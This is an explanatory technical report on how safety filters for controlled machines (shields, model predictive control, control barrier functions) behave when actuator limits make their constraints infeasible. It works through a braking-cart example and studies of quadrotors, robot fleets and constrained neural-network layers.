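# What happens to hard safety guarantees when their constraints cannot be met

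## What a hard safety guarantee says and how a controller enforces it

A hard safety guarantee is a proof that a controlled machine will never violate a stated condition. The condition might be that a robot arm never touches the person working beside it, or that a car never comes closer than a set distance to the car ahead. Engineers call such a condition a hard constraint when the controller may never violate it to improve performance, no matter how much time or energy that would save.

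Demand for these proofs has grown with machine learning. A policy, the rule that turns what a machine senses into what it does, can now be learned through training instead of derived from an engineer's equations, and it may perform very well without such a proof. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates the guarantees that come with each family of learning methods. It lists "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error without a model of the system. A common response is to leave the policy unchanged and place a safety filter between it and the motors. The filter is software that checks each proposed action and changes it when it would break a safety condition.

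### A cart, a wall and a safe set

A cart rolling toward a wall illustrates all the parts of the problem. Its state, meaning the quantities that together with its future actions determine where it goes, consists of the distance p to the wall in metres and the speed v toward the wall in metres per second. The action is the braking a, and the actuator limit, the most braking the hardware can deliver, is 1 m/s². The constraint is p ≥ 0. The distance shrinks at rate v, and the speed shrinks at rate a. The driving policy never proposes braking, so all braking must come from the filter. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026), a tutorial on what safety proofs in robotics do and do not establish, uses the same system with the same limit.

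A cart can satisfy the constraint now and still be unsafe. One centimetre from the wall at 3 m/s, it satisfies p ≥ 0 but will hit the wall even under full braking. Safety depends on the stopping distance. Full braking reduces the speed by 1 m/s every second, so a cart at speed v needs v seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v × v/2 = v²/2 metres. That is half a metre at 1 m/s and two metres at 2 m/s.

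The cart can stay off the wall forever exactly when p ≥ v²/2. The states that satisfy this inequality form a safe set, which is a set of states in which the system can provably be kept for all future time. The proof must show that the set is forward invariant, meaning that under the chosen controller, a system that starts in the set stays in it.

For the cart, a line of algebra gives the largest possible safe set. For other machines, a numerical method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can approximate this set on a grid of states, but Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Designers of larger systems therefore usually settle for a smaller safe set or a method that doesn't require computing the set explicitly.

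### The general form of the guarantee

Every guarantee of this sort is conditional. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write the general form as an implication with two premises:

(the proof holds for the model) and (the assumptions hold for the real system) ⇒ (the guarantee holds for the real system)

A hard safety guarantee is a theorem that the constraint holds at every step if the assumptions hold. The cart's model is the pair of equations above. Its assumptions include that the brakes deliver 1 m/s², the readings of p and v are correct, the wall doesn't move, and the cart starts inside the safe set. If any of these assumptions fails, the theorem is still true of the model but no longer applies to the cart.

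Li and colleagues found 423 assumptions behind 321 guarantees in 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024. Safety was the most common guarantee, often limited to particular starting conditions. Authors rarely stated their assumptions about neural networks explicitly. The most important assumption for the rest of this report is that, at every moment, the software can find and the hardware can carry out an action that meets the constraint. Li and colleagues categorize this as "actuation feasibility".

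A theorem can also assume its own conclusion. Kim writes out a deliberately empty example, which assumes that some policy keeps the system in a set and concludes that the system stays in the set under that policy. The proof is valid, but the theorem also covers a cart that starts at the wall and moves into it at the speed of light, because it assumes that the cart is safe. Kim complains that published guarantees often have this structure, with the hard part assumed and never checked.

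### Shields: removing unsafe actions

The most direct way to enforce a constraint is to make the dangerous actions unavailable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced a device called a shield that does this for learning systems. Before the system runs, the shield's designers need a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold now, next or always. They also need an abstraction, a coarse model with finitely many states that allows for everything the real environment might do.

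An algorithm then models the problem as a game between the system and its environment. In each round, the environment picks the next observation and the system picks an action. The system loses if play ever reaches an unsafe state. Solving the game yields the winning region, which is the set of states from which the system can avoid losing forever, whatever the environment does. At run time, the shield permits an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in that region.

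The paper's example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, the outflow is between 0 and 1 litres per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The shield's rules for when to act are derived from the game, which here has 602 states, rather than set by hand. The valve must stay shut above 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres before the valve may close again. When the water runs low, the shield opens the valve until the level is back to 4 litres.

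A shield can act before or after the learner chooses an action. A shield that acts before the choice gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A shield that acts after the choice replaces unsafe actions with safe ones, and it must stay on after training because the learner may still propose unsafe actions. If the cart's two actions are "coast" and "brake fully", the first kind of shield would remove "coast" from the list whenever coasting for one more time step might leave the cart unable to stop.

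Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the specification and interferes as little as the abstraction allows. They also prove that the shield never runs out of actions, since every state in the winning region has at least one action that leads back into it. These results depend on the abstraction. If the environment does something that the abstraction rules out, the game counts the round as a win for the system, and the proof does not cover what happens next. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review in *Communications of the ACM*, covers the models behind shields and the different guarantees they can deliver.

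### Planning ahead under constraints

Model predictive control plans ahead while the machine runs. At each time step, the controller uses a model to plan a sequence of actions over a fixed number of steps, keeping every action within the actuator limits and every predicted state within the constraints. It applies only the first action, measures the new state and plans again.

A finite plan does not guarantee that the constraints will hold after its last step. The usual remedy is to require the plan to end in a terminal set, a set of states from which some simple, known controller can keep the constraints satisfied indefinitely. For the cart, the terminal set can be all states where it is stopped short of the wall.

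Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, turned this kind of planning into a filter for learned policies. Their program searches for a plan that

minimises ‖u₀ − proposed action‖, subject to the model, the constraints at every step, and a last state in the terminal set

where u₀ is the first action of the plan and the double bars measure the size of the difference. If the proposed action can begin a safe plan, it passes unchanged. Otherwise the filter applies the nearest action that can. So the safe set exists only implicitly, as the collection of states from which the program finds a plan. A cheaper relative, model predictive shielding, skips the optimisation. As Schoellig and colleagues describe it, the software simulates one fixed backup policy from the next state and overrides the learned policy if that simulation does not stay within the constraints.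 For the cart the backup policy would be full braking.

### Control barrier functions and the quadratic program

A control barrier function assigns each state x a number h(x) that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. Proving safety then only requires showing that h never falls below zero, which needs neither a game nor a planning horizon.

The underlying mathematics dates from the 1940s, when Nagumo showed that a system without inputs stays in such a set exactly when h is not decreasing at the boundary. Later barrier methods wanted a condition that applied everywhere in the set, and many of them required that h never decrease at all. That is far stricter than safety demands, since it would forbid a cart a hundred metres away from rolling any closer. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, used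 a weaker condition:

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here u is the action, ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action, and α is a function that is zero at zero and increases from there. So h may fall quickly while it is large, more slowly as it shrinks, and not at all once it reaches zero. The simplest choice is α(h) = γh, where the gain γ is positive. Then h can fall at a rate of at most γh, so it can approach zero no faster than exponentially and never crosses it. A large gain lets the system approach the boundary fast and brake late.

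A function h is a control barrier function if, at every state in the region the proof covers, at least one permitted action satisfies the inequality. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) shows that, given such a function and some smoothness conditions, any sufficiently regular controller that always picks such an action makes the safe set forward invariant. By the same theorem, if the region extends beyond the safe set, the controller also drives the system back when noise or a modelling error pushes it slightly out.

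To use the inequality as a filter, the software solves a small optimisation problem at each control step. With k(x) for the action that the policy proposes and U for the set of actions that the actuators permit, the problem is:

minimise ‖u − k(x)‖² over all u in U, subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The filter chooses the action closest to the policy's proposed action from among the permitted actions that satisfy the barrier inequality. If the action enters the equations of motion linearly and the actuator limits are linear too, this is a quadratic program, a problem with a squared objective and linear constraints that standard software solves quickly. If the proposed action already satisfies the inequality, the filter leaves it unchanged.

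Actuator limits make this difficult. In *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015) point out that with unlimited actuators, any h whose rate of change responds to the action everywhere qualifies as a barrier function. Their program, which has one constraint and no actuator limits, has a closed-form solution. When U is bounded, the program may have no solution at some states, and then the filter has no action to return.

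Designers often put a performance goal into the same optimization program as the safety constraint. An adaptive cruise control should hold the driver's chosen speed and must keep its distance from the car ahead, and the two conflict whenever that car is slower than the chosen speed. Ames and colleagues resolve the conflict by adding a variable that lets the controller miss the speed goal, with a penalty for doing so, while the distance constraint stays hard. A designer could relax the safety constraint in the same way, but that would change the guarantee.

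### Where learning enters

Learning can supply the policy, the model of the dynamics or the barrier itself, and the consequences for the proof differ a great deal.

A learned policy is the easiest case because every action passes through the filter, so the proof does not depend on how the policy works or how good it is. The same proof would hold if the cart's policy were a neural network with a billion parameters.

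A learned model is harder to handle because the filter's predictions are only as good as the data. Designers can bound the model's error and require the constraint to hold for every error within the bound, or they can use a statistical model that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions and accept a probabilistic guarantee. Wabersich and Zeilinger take the second approach. Their full method tightens the constraints in the plan to leave room for error, so that all constraints hold at all times with at least a probability the designer chooses. This is weaker than a guarantee that the constraints always hold, but it covers the whole run rather than an average over steps.

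With a learned barrier, the inequality at the centre of the proof comes from data. *Learning-based Parameterized Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Systems* (2024) takes this approach for systems whose equations are unknown. Kim distinguishes candidate barrier functions from valid ones. A candidate is any smooth function whose non-negative region contains no state that already violates the constraint. It becomes valid only when someone has verified that a permitted action satisfies the inequality at every state in the claimed set, under the real actuator limits. Training alone does not verify this, and the cart example shows that picking a formula by hand from the geometry of the scene does not either.

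### The barrier condition for the cart

The obvious choice of h for the cart is the distance itself, h = p. Its rate of change, ḣ = −v, does not include the braking a, because braking changes the distance only by changing the speed. The filter therefore cannot use the inequality above to decide how hard to brake. Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, handle such cases by applying the barrier idea more than once, and twice is enough for the cart.

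Start by turning the first inequality into a new function. With a gain of 1,

ψ = ḣ + h = p − v

As long as ψ stays at zero or above, h satisfies its barrier inequality and the cart stays off the wall. So the task is now to keep ψ from going negative, and the same condition does that, again with a gain of 1:

ψ̇ + ψ ≥ 0

The rate of change of ψ is that of p minus that of v, which gives ψ̇ = −v + a. The braking has appeared. Substituting,

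(−v + a) + (p − v) ≥ 0, and therefore a ≥ 2v − p

This is the second-order barrier condition for the cart, and the filter's quadratic program reduces to picking the smallest braking between 0 and 1 m/s² that satisfies it. Xiao and Belta's theorem also requires both h and ψ to be non-negative at the start, so the cart must start with p ≥ 0 and p ≥ v.

Suppose a cart approaches from far away at 2 m/s. The condition requires braking of at least 4 − p, which is negative until the cart is 4 metres from the wall, so the filter lets the policy coast to that point and then starts braking. *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) describes a condition of this type as a damped second-order system, like a spring that settles without overshooting. Solving the equation gives a distance of (4 + 2t)e^(−t) metres after t seconds of braking. The braking peaks at about 0.74 m/s² after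 one second, well within the limit, and the cart creeps toward the wall without reaching it. The guarantee works as intended here, but with these gains the filter starts braking at twice the physical stopping distance of 2 metres.

The stopping distance v²/2 and the barrier condition 2v − p answer different questions. One tells whether the brakes can still prevent a collision, and the other how much braking the filter demands at this instant. Three further starting states will serve to compare them:

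| | Distance p | Speed v |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 6 m | 3 m/s |
| Run 2 | 4.8 m | 3 m/s |
| Run 3 | 5 m | 4 m/s |

All three satisfy p ≥ 0 and p ≥ v at the start, and in all three the policy proposes no braking.

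## Infeasibility: when no permitted action meets the constraint

The barrier condition requires braking of at least 2v − p, and the brakes deliver at most 1 m/s². Working out that requirement and the stopping distance v²/2 for each of the three starting states gives:

| | Distance to the wall | Stopping distance | Braking required at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 6 m | 4.5 m | 0 |
| Run 2 | 4.8 m | 4.5 m | 1.2 m/s² |
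| Run 3 | 5 m | 8 m | 3 m/s² |

In Runs 2 and 3, the filter's quadratic program has no solution at the first instant. The software would report both runs as "infeasible", although only one of the two carts is bound to crash.

### Three reasons for having no answer

The cart in Run 3 needs 8 metres to stop and has only 5. No permitted action can prevent the collision, so no choice of barrier, gain or solver can either. In Run 2, by contrast, full braking would stop the cart 0.3 metres short of the wall, but the filter's condition excludes it because 1 is less than 1.2.

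*On the Degree of Safety* (2026) calls the situation in Run 3 intrinsic infeasibility and the one in Run 2 representational infeasibility. It recommends finding out which kind is present before changing the barrier or the gains. In its example, which uses the cart's equations with a wall on each side, retuning restored feasibility only for a while. The same happens in Run 2, where the condition is a ≥ v − k(p − v) and k is the second gain. Raising k from 1 to 1.2 lowers the required braking from 1.2 to 0.84, which the brakes can deliver. But p − v shrinks as the cart approaches the wall, and after about a tenth of a second the required braking again exceeds the brakes' limit of 1.

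A program can also have a solution that the solver doesn't find in time. Wu, Xiao and Braatz (2025), in *EIQP*, point out that a late answer leaves the machine running open-loop, meaning without feedback from its current state. Nearly all solvers cap the number of iterations, but a cap limits only the computing time and says nothing about how good the returned action is. Wu and colleagues built a solver whose iteration count depends only on the number of constraints n and the tolerance ε:

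iterations = log((n + 1)/ε) ÷ −log(1 − 0.414213/√(n + 1)), rounded up

For ten constraints and a tolerance of one in a million, that is 122 iterations, regardless of the other numbers in the problem. Within that time, the solver either returns a solution or detects that none exists. This removes the timing problem, but an "infeasible" result still doesn't distinguish Run 2 from Run 3.

### Feasible now and feasible later

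In Run 1, the required braking starts at zero, so the filter lets the cart coast for an instant and then applies the least braking that the condition allows. Solving the equation of motion gives a required braking of 3t·e^(−t) after t seconds. This exceeds the cart's maximum of 1 m/s² after about 0.62 seconds, and the program has no solution from then on. At that point the cart is 4.23 metres from the wall, moving at 2.62 m/s, and needs 3.42 metres to stop, so full braking would still prevent a collision. The filter caused the infeasibility by applying the least braking allowed, which left more to do later.

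A problem is pointwise feasible at a state if some permitted action satisfies all the constraints there. Recursive feasibility is a stronger property, which means that a problem that is feasible now stays feasible at every later step under the controller. A guarantee for all future time needs recursive feasibility, but Run 1 has only pointwise feasibility.

Model predictive control gets recursive feasibility from its terminal set. If the controller has a plan that meets every constraint at one step, then at the next step it can drop the first action, keep the rest, and add one action from the simple controller that holds the system in the terminal set. The new plan also meets every constraint, so the argument repeats at each step. *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems* (2026) proves a typical version that allows for disturbances.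 If the problem is feasible when the controller switches on, it stays feasible for every disturbance within an assumed bound. The theorem covers the actuator limit only if a computed bound on the control input falls below that limit; otherwise someone must check the running system.

A barrier filter has no earlier plan to reuse. A designer could add a second barrier that keeps the system where the first one is feasible, but the second must be feasible too, which could require a third, and so on. *A Recursive CBF Framework for Safety under State Uncertainty* (2026) describes this regress and gives a case where it ends. It also ends for the cart. The first barrier's condition is feasible while 1 + p − 2v ≥ 0. At the edge of that region, staying inside takes braking of v/2, which the brakes can supply at speeds up to 2 m/s. The cart never speeds up, so if it starts at 2 m/s or less, it needs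 no third barrier. The proof then covers all such starts with p ≥ v and p ≥ 2v − 1. All three runs start outside that set.

### Where infeasibility comes from

Because actuators are limited, anything that raises the required action or weakens the available one can make the filter's program infeasible.

Disturbances can also make the constraint impossible to meet. If the floor slopes toward the wall and adds 0.2 m/s² of acceleration, full braking slows the cart at only 0.8 m/s². The stopping distance in Run 2 grows from 4.5 to 5.6 metres, and a cart that full braking could have stopped in time now hits the wall.

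Model error usually makes the constraint stricter, because a careful designer adds a margin to account for it. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) adds such margins for systems that estimate their own parameters while running. The margins are largest at the start, when parameter uncertainty is greatest, and they increase the control effort needed. The paper states that its program is not guaranteed to be feasible, and its result assumes feasibility.

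Constraints can also conflict with each other. If a cart must brake at 0.7 m/s² or more to avoid the wall, but at 0.5 m/s² or less to avoid a vehicle close behind, it can satisfy either constraint alone but not both. In *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, Yang and He (2026) construct a case in which two compatible constraints become incompatible one control step later, although each remains feasible alone. As a remedy, they predict the joint margin one step ahead for nine candidate actions and use it to choose among them.

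Some systems start outside the safe set, as the cart does in Run 3. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van can also put a car outside its safe set, even if the filter has made no error. Moving obstacles also add a term to h's rate of change that the controller cannot influence, so the proof needs a bound on their speed.

Learned barriers can also cause infeasibility, because training rarely checks them against the actuator limits. Training usually penalises violations of the barrier inequality only at sampled states, which leaves every other state unchecked. A related problem arises when several barriers apply at once, because one action within the input limits must satisfy them all. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) describes the existence of such an action as a question "which we assume rather than solve".

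### A quadrotor that must turn before it can brake

Unlike the cart, a quadrotor cannot brake at full strength immediately. Its rotors push along one axis of its body, and it must rotate that axis before the thrust can slow it down. In *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits*, Shi, Wen and Liu (2026) worked out how this delay affects a barrier based on stopping distance.

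That barrier is the cart's p ≥ v²/2 with a different braking limit. In the worst case, the thrust points straight at the obstacle, and the first quarter-turn gives no braking. During that time the quadrotor covers a further πv/(2ω) metres, where ω is its fastest rate of turn. At the simulated vehicle's 3.05 radians per second and a closing speed of 5 m/s, this is 2.6 metres, while the braking distance is less than 0.6 metres. Between those distances, the barrier certifies states from which the quadrotor cannot avoid a collision. Shi and colleagues fixed this by making the barrier depend on the last thrust direction as well as position and velocity.

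In a comparison of five controllers over 550 simulated episodes, the new controller completed all 110 of its episodes. In a separate comparison with 20 episodes per scenario, the stopping-distance barrier failed in 15% of episodes in one scenario and 25% in another.

The comparison also separates two kinds of failure. In a soundness failure, the certificate approves a state from which the vehicle cannot escape. In a feasibility failure, the certificate correctly rejects the state, but the vehicle is already in it and the filter has no acceptable action. One baseline simulated a fixed escape manoeuvre at each step and accepted an action only if the manoeuvre would work from the resulting state. It never approved an inescapable state, but at 37 steps the manoeuvre could not succeed, and the vehicle collided in 2 of 30 head-on encounters and 6 of 30 with a turning obstacle. A different manoeuvre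 might have worked at some of those 37 steps, but the collisions show that a certificate can be correct about every state it approves and still leave the vehicle without a safe action.

### Kim's argument about assumed safety

The cart and the quadrotor both show that a safety theorem can be correct and still not apply. For barrier functions, Kim's objection to theorems that assume their own conclusion runs as follows:

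1. The barrier theorem covers only valid barrier functions, and a function taken from geometry is a mere candidate until someone has checked it.
2. At any state where no permitted action satisfies the candidate's inequality, the filter has no defined output and the theorem is silent.
3. A paper that applies the theorem to an unchecked candidate has therefore assumed that a safe action always exists, which is most of what it set out to prove.

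The first two steps follow from the definitions. The third depends on what a given paper checks, and some papers state the assumption explicitly. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Zinage and Bakolas, 2025) describes how filter programs become infeasible when goals conflict or inputs have limits, but it also assumes at the outset that a safe and stabilising controller exists for its system. The assumption is reasonable in itself, since no method can protect a system that has no safe controller. It becomes a problem when a paper presents it as something the method achieved, or when nobody checks that it holds for the machine in question.

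Solvability alone doesn't satisfy the theorem, which also needs a controller whose output doesn't change too abruptly from one state to the next. Zinage and Bakolas repeat a known counterexample, a quadratic program that always has exactly one solution, but whose solution changes arbitrarily steeply near one state.

Kim adds that many demonstrations use machines that are hard to make unsafe. A system is passively safe if it stays in the safe set when the controller does nothing. A robot modelled as moving at exactly the commanded velocity is passively safe among fixed obstacles, because a command of zero stops it at once. A paper may state its theorem for machines with momentum and then test it only on a passively safe robot.

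To show the difference, Kim simulated three systems in a 10 by 10 metre space with ten round obstacles, running 100 random trials per setting. Two were passively safe, a robot with directly commanded velocity and a three-joint arm. Neither collided in any trial, even when a naive rule replaced the barrier and required only that the next predicted position be free of collision. The third was a robot with momentum and a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s². With the naive rule, it collided in 87–93% of trials, and the solver never reported infeasibility. With a barrier filter, the results depended on the two gains, which were equal, and on the robot's speed limit. Each cell gives the collision rate and then the infeasibility rate:

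| Both gains | Limit 1 m/s | Limit 3 m/s | Limit 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| 3 | 0% / 0% | 33% / 4% | 30% / 5% |
| 4 | 17% / 0% | 68% / 4% | 60% / 8% |
| 5 | 50% / 1% | 82% / 2% | 74% / 7% |

The collisions prove that the candidates with high gains were invalid under the tested conditions. But as Kim acknowledges, 100 trials without a collision do not establish that a safe action exists at every state. Collisions were also far more common than reported infeasibility, so counting solver failures would have missed most collisions.

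A second study trained robots to move through crowds, with 500 test episodes per setting. Among 20 moving obstacles, the basic learned policy collided in 19.4% of episodes. Adding a barrier-based reward during training reduced this to 15.6%. Adding a filter at run time reduced it to 10.8% without the barrier-based reward and 9.8% with it. Although the filter enforced hard constraints, the robots still collided in about one episode in ten. Kim attributes this to constraints that compete or become incompatible under limited actuation, and to errors from acting only at intervals.

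### The remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to narrow the guarantee. For the cart, the original filter stays feasible forever if the proof covers only starts with p ≥ 2v and speeds up to 2.7 m/s. A cart that begins braking at p = 2v needs braking of at most v/e, where e ≈ 2.718, and this stays below 1 in that range. However, the guarantee then excludes all three runs, including the two in which the cart could stop. Someone must also ensure that the cart never leaves the smaller domain.

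Lower gains make the filter brake earlier and more softly. For a cart approaching from far away at 3 m/s, halving both gains reduces peak braking from 1.10 to 0.55 m/s², but the filter starts braking 12 metres from the wall even though the cart can stop in 4.5 metres. In Run 1, halving the gains makes matters worse, because the cart starts at 6 metres, well inside the new braking distance, and the filter would immediately require 1.5 m/s². Lower gains therefore have to be in place before the approach begins.

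A longer look-ahead avoids some of this conservatism. A filter that simulates full braking from the next state would accept every state with p ≥ v²/2, and the carts in Runs 1 and 2 would stop in time. Shi and colleagues measured the effect of look-ahead alone by imposing their barrier condition either at all 20 steps of a plan or only at the next step. In head-on encounters, checking only the next step reduced the median closest approach from 3.26 metres to 0.21 metres and the success rate from 100% to 57%. The 20-step check took about 47 milliseconds per decision and the one-step check about 35, both within the 100-millisecond control period. Even the 20-step version has no proof of recursive feasibility, and all the tests were in simulation.

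A global planner can look even further ahead and discard any route through states where the barrier condition has no solution. But Kim notes that if the barrier is overcautious, the planner may report that no route exists when one does.

### Certifying feasibility in advance

Designers can also compute whether an acceptable action exists and how large the margin or shortfall is. *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters* (Sah and Keshavan, 2026) defines a feasibility reserve for this purpose. With one constraint, the reserve is what the actuators can supply minus what the constraint requires. The cart's reserve is 1 − (2v − p), which gives +1 for Run 1, −0.2 for Run 2 and −2 for Run 3. With many constraints, the reserve is the smallest such difference over weighted combinations of the constraints. The program has a solution exactly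 when the reserve is zero or more.

Separating demand from supply shows which repairs could work. Under the standard construction, changing the gains alters only the demand. Stronger actuators increase the supply, except where the constraints push in directions that cancel out or in which the robots cannot act. The same calculation identifies the constraints responsible for infeasibility. In 52 infeasible moments among simulated fleets of 6 to 16 vehicles, dropping the constraint it identified restored feasibility in 94% of cases, compared with 4–6% for dropping the one between the closest pair or choosing by similar rules of thumb. This helps locate the cause, but dropping the constraint is not a safe fix because it was there to prevent a collision.

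Sah and Keshavan then used the reserve to divide the work of avoidance among robots that each solve their own small program. In 160 simulated tasks with robots of unequal strength, splitting each constraint equally left at least one robot's program infeasible at 51% of control steps. Their optimised split reduced this to 6.2%, and the number of runs with a safety violation from 118 to 24. A single central program for the whole fleet was still infeasible at 5.6% of steps, so most of the remaining infeasibility did not come from dividing the work. A positive reserve at one instant doesn't rule out a negative one later, as Run 1 shows.

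For linear systems, a certificate can cover all future time. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) considers the set of states in which the barrier and its intermediate functions, such as ψ for the cart, are all non-negative. When the constraints are also linear, a linear program can check that the filter has a solution throughout this set. Under some further conditions on the filter, the system then never leaves the set, so the filter never becomes infeasible.

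Mousavi and colleagues' test case uses the cart's equations, with an acceleration limit of 2 in either direction and five constraints on position and speed. With the original gains, the set contained a state at position 2 and velocity −2.8 where one constraint required an acceleration of 2.6, more than the limit allows. They reduced the first gain of the two position constraints from 1 to 1/2, which shrank the set and removed such states. Using the linear program, they then found that a common final gain works exactly when it is at least 7/19, or about 0.37, and chose 0.4. The limits on position and speed stayed the same, but the guarantee now covers fewer starting states.

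In this result a higher final gain makes the filter easier to satisfy, while in Kim's simulations higher gains led to collisions. These findings are compatible because Kim raised both gains together. The first gain determines which states the proof is meant to cover, and the final gain determines how soon the filter must act within them. For the cart, the edge of this set is p = v. The required braking there is v for any final gain, so changing the final gain cannot help above 1 m/s. Halving the first gain moves the edge to p = 2v and raises this limit to 2 m/s. Mousavi and colleagues give a test for such obstructions, which a designer can use to decide when to stop tuning and change the design.

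### Neural networks with hard output constraints

Some researchers build the constraint into the neural network itself, which seems to make a separate filter unnecessary. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds a final layer that forces the output y to satisfy A(x)y ≤ b(x), a set of linear inequalities that can change with the input x. If the raw output already satisfies them, the layer leaves it unchanged. Otherwise, the layer projects the output onto the boundaries of various subsets of the constraints, discards the projections that violate any constraint, and returns the remaining one nearest the raw output.

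The theorem guarantees that the output satisfies the constraints for every input, but it assumes that at least one such output always exists. Run 2 would break that assumption because the barrier condition requires a ≥ 1.2 and the brakes require a ≤ 1. The layer chooses the nearest value that meets all the constraints, and here there would be none. Like the quadratic program, the learned layer has no guarantee in this case.

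Zhao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated wheeled robot with three fixed obstacles, using barrier candidates and limits on the commanded speeds. Their network violated no constraints, while an ordinary network trained with penalties violated 2.6% of them. But this robot moves at exactly the commanded speed, and zero is a permitted command. Wherever the barrier values are non-negative, standing still satisfies every barrier condition, so an acceptable output always exists. The robot is passively safe in Kim's sense, and the experiment does not test the feasibility assumption for machines with momentum. The paper's impact statement does limit the guarantees to the specified constraints and "their feasibility assumptions".

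*Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) handles a wider class of constraints and also assumes that every input has at least one acceptable output. Its layer finds the nearest acceptable output by repeated approximation, and the proof that it converges needs strict feasibility, a slightly stronger condition. In use, the layer stops after a fixed number of rounds. Its output satisfies the equality constraints exactly but may miss the inequalities by a small amount, which shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

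## Slack variables: what a relaxed constraint still guarantees

A hard safety filter has no action to return when its constraints cannot all be met at once. A standard remedy is to add a slack variable, which measures how far the filter relaxes a constraint, and to penalize its use. Enough slack makes any constraint satisfiable, so the filter's optimization problem always has a solution. How much of the guarantee remains depends on which constraint has the slack and on the form of the penalty.

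### From the speed goal to the safety constraint

The early barrier filters had slack only on the performance goal, such as the chosen speed in Ames and colleagues' cruise control. Xu and colleagues contrast this design with one that combined safety and performance in a single control law and produced no law when the two conflicted. Slack on the speed goal resolves the conflict without affecting the safety proof, because the slack does not appear in the barrier inequality.

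This works as long as the safety constraint has a solution of its own. When limited actuators leave it without one, relaxing the speed goal does not help. Later filters therefore put slack on the safety constraint:

minimise ‖u − k(x)‖² + penalty(δ) over u in U and δ ≥ 0, subject to ḣ(x, u) + δ ≥ −α(h(x))

As before, k(x) is the proposed action and U is the set of actions the actuators permit. The slack δ is the amount by which the chosen action may violate the barrier inequality. The actuator limits stay hard because a penalty cannot change what the actuators can physically do.

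*V-OCBF* (Tayal, Tayal and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that learns a barrier function from recorded data, without a model of the system, and then uses it in a filter. The quadratic program in the main text has a hard safety constraint, but an appendix on feasibility adds slack to that constraint, with a penalty of λδ², because actuator limits could otherwise leave the program without a solution. The slack is meant to relax the constraint only "when strictly necessary". The paper reports that the slack stayed close to zero throughout the experiments, but the appendix gives no figures.

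One of those experiments simulated a car that moves at a fixed speed and must steer to avoid an obstacle. An imitation-learned policy was safe in 48.9% of episodes on its own and in 98.3% with the filter, or 99.5% when the filter used the car's true equations instead of learned ones. Some filtered episodes failed even though the slack reportedly stayed near zero. Slack measures only how far an action misses the learned inequality, as computed from the filter's model, so it does not reflect errors in the barrier or the model. Tayal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has formally verified their barrier and that its guarantees remain empirical.

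### How the penalty determines the slack

Suppose the action is a single number and the proposed action falls short of the barrier inequality by d. For the cart, whose policy never brakes, d is the required braking 2v − p whenever that is positive. The filter can close the gap by changing the action, which costs the square of the change, or leave part of it open as slack. With a squared penalty of weight w, the problem and its solution are:

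minimise (d − δ)² + wδ², which gives δ = d/(1 + w)

The slack is positive for every finite weight, even when the actuators could have closed the whole gap. A squared penalty is flat at zero, so the first small amount of slack costs almost nothing and saves a noticeable amount of correction. A linear penalty behaves differently:

minimise (d − δ)² + wδ, which gives δ = d − w/2 if w < 2d, and δ = 0 if w ≥ 2d

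Here the first unit of slack costs w and saves 2d. Once w reaches 2d, using slack never pays.

A squared penalty can cause a collision that a hard constraint would prevent. The hard filter keeps a cart that approaches from far away at 2 m/s off the wall. With a squared penalty of weight 1, the filter supplies only half the required braking at each moment, and the same cart hits the wall at 0.42 m/s. The brakes could have met the constraint throughout, so the penalty alone causes this collision. Increasing the weight quickly reduces the error. At weight 10 the cart reaches the wall at less than 1 mm/s, and at weight 1,000 the effect is too small to measure.

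The threshold of 2d is an instance of the exact penalty theorem. Each constraint in an optimisation problem has a multiplier, which is the rate at which the lowest cost rises as the constraint tightens. In the example above, the lowest cost without slack is d², so the multiplier is 2d. The theorem covers convex problems, such as these quadratic programs, with a linear penalty and a separate slack variable for each constraint. If the hard problem has a solution and the penalty weight exceeds the largest multiplier, the relaxed problem has the same solution, with zero slack. If all the constraints share one slack variable, the weight must exceed the sum of the multipliers. *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control* (Kerrigan and Maciejowski, 2000) covers the use of exact penalties in predictive control.

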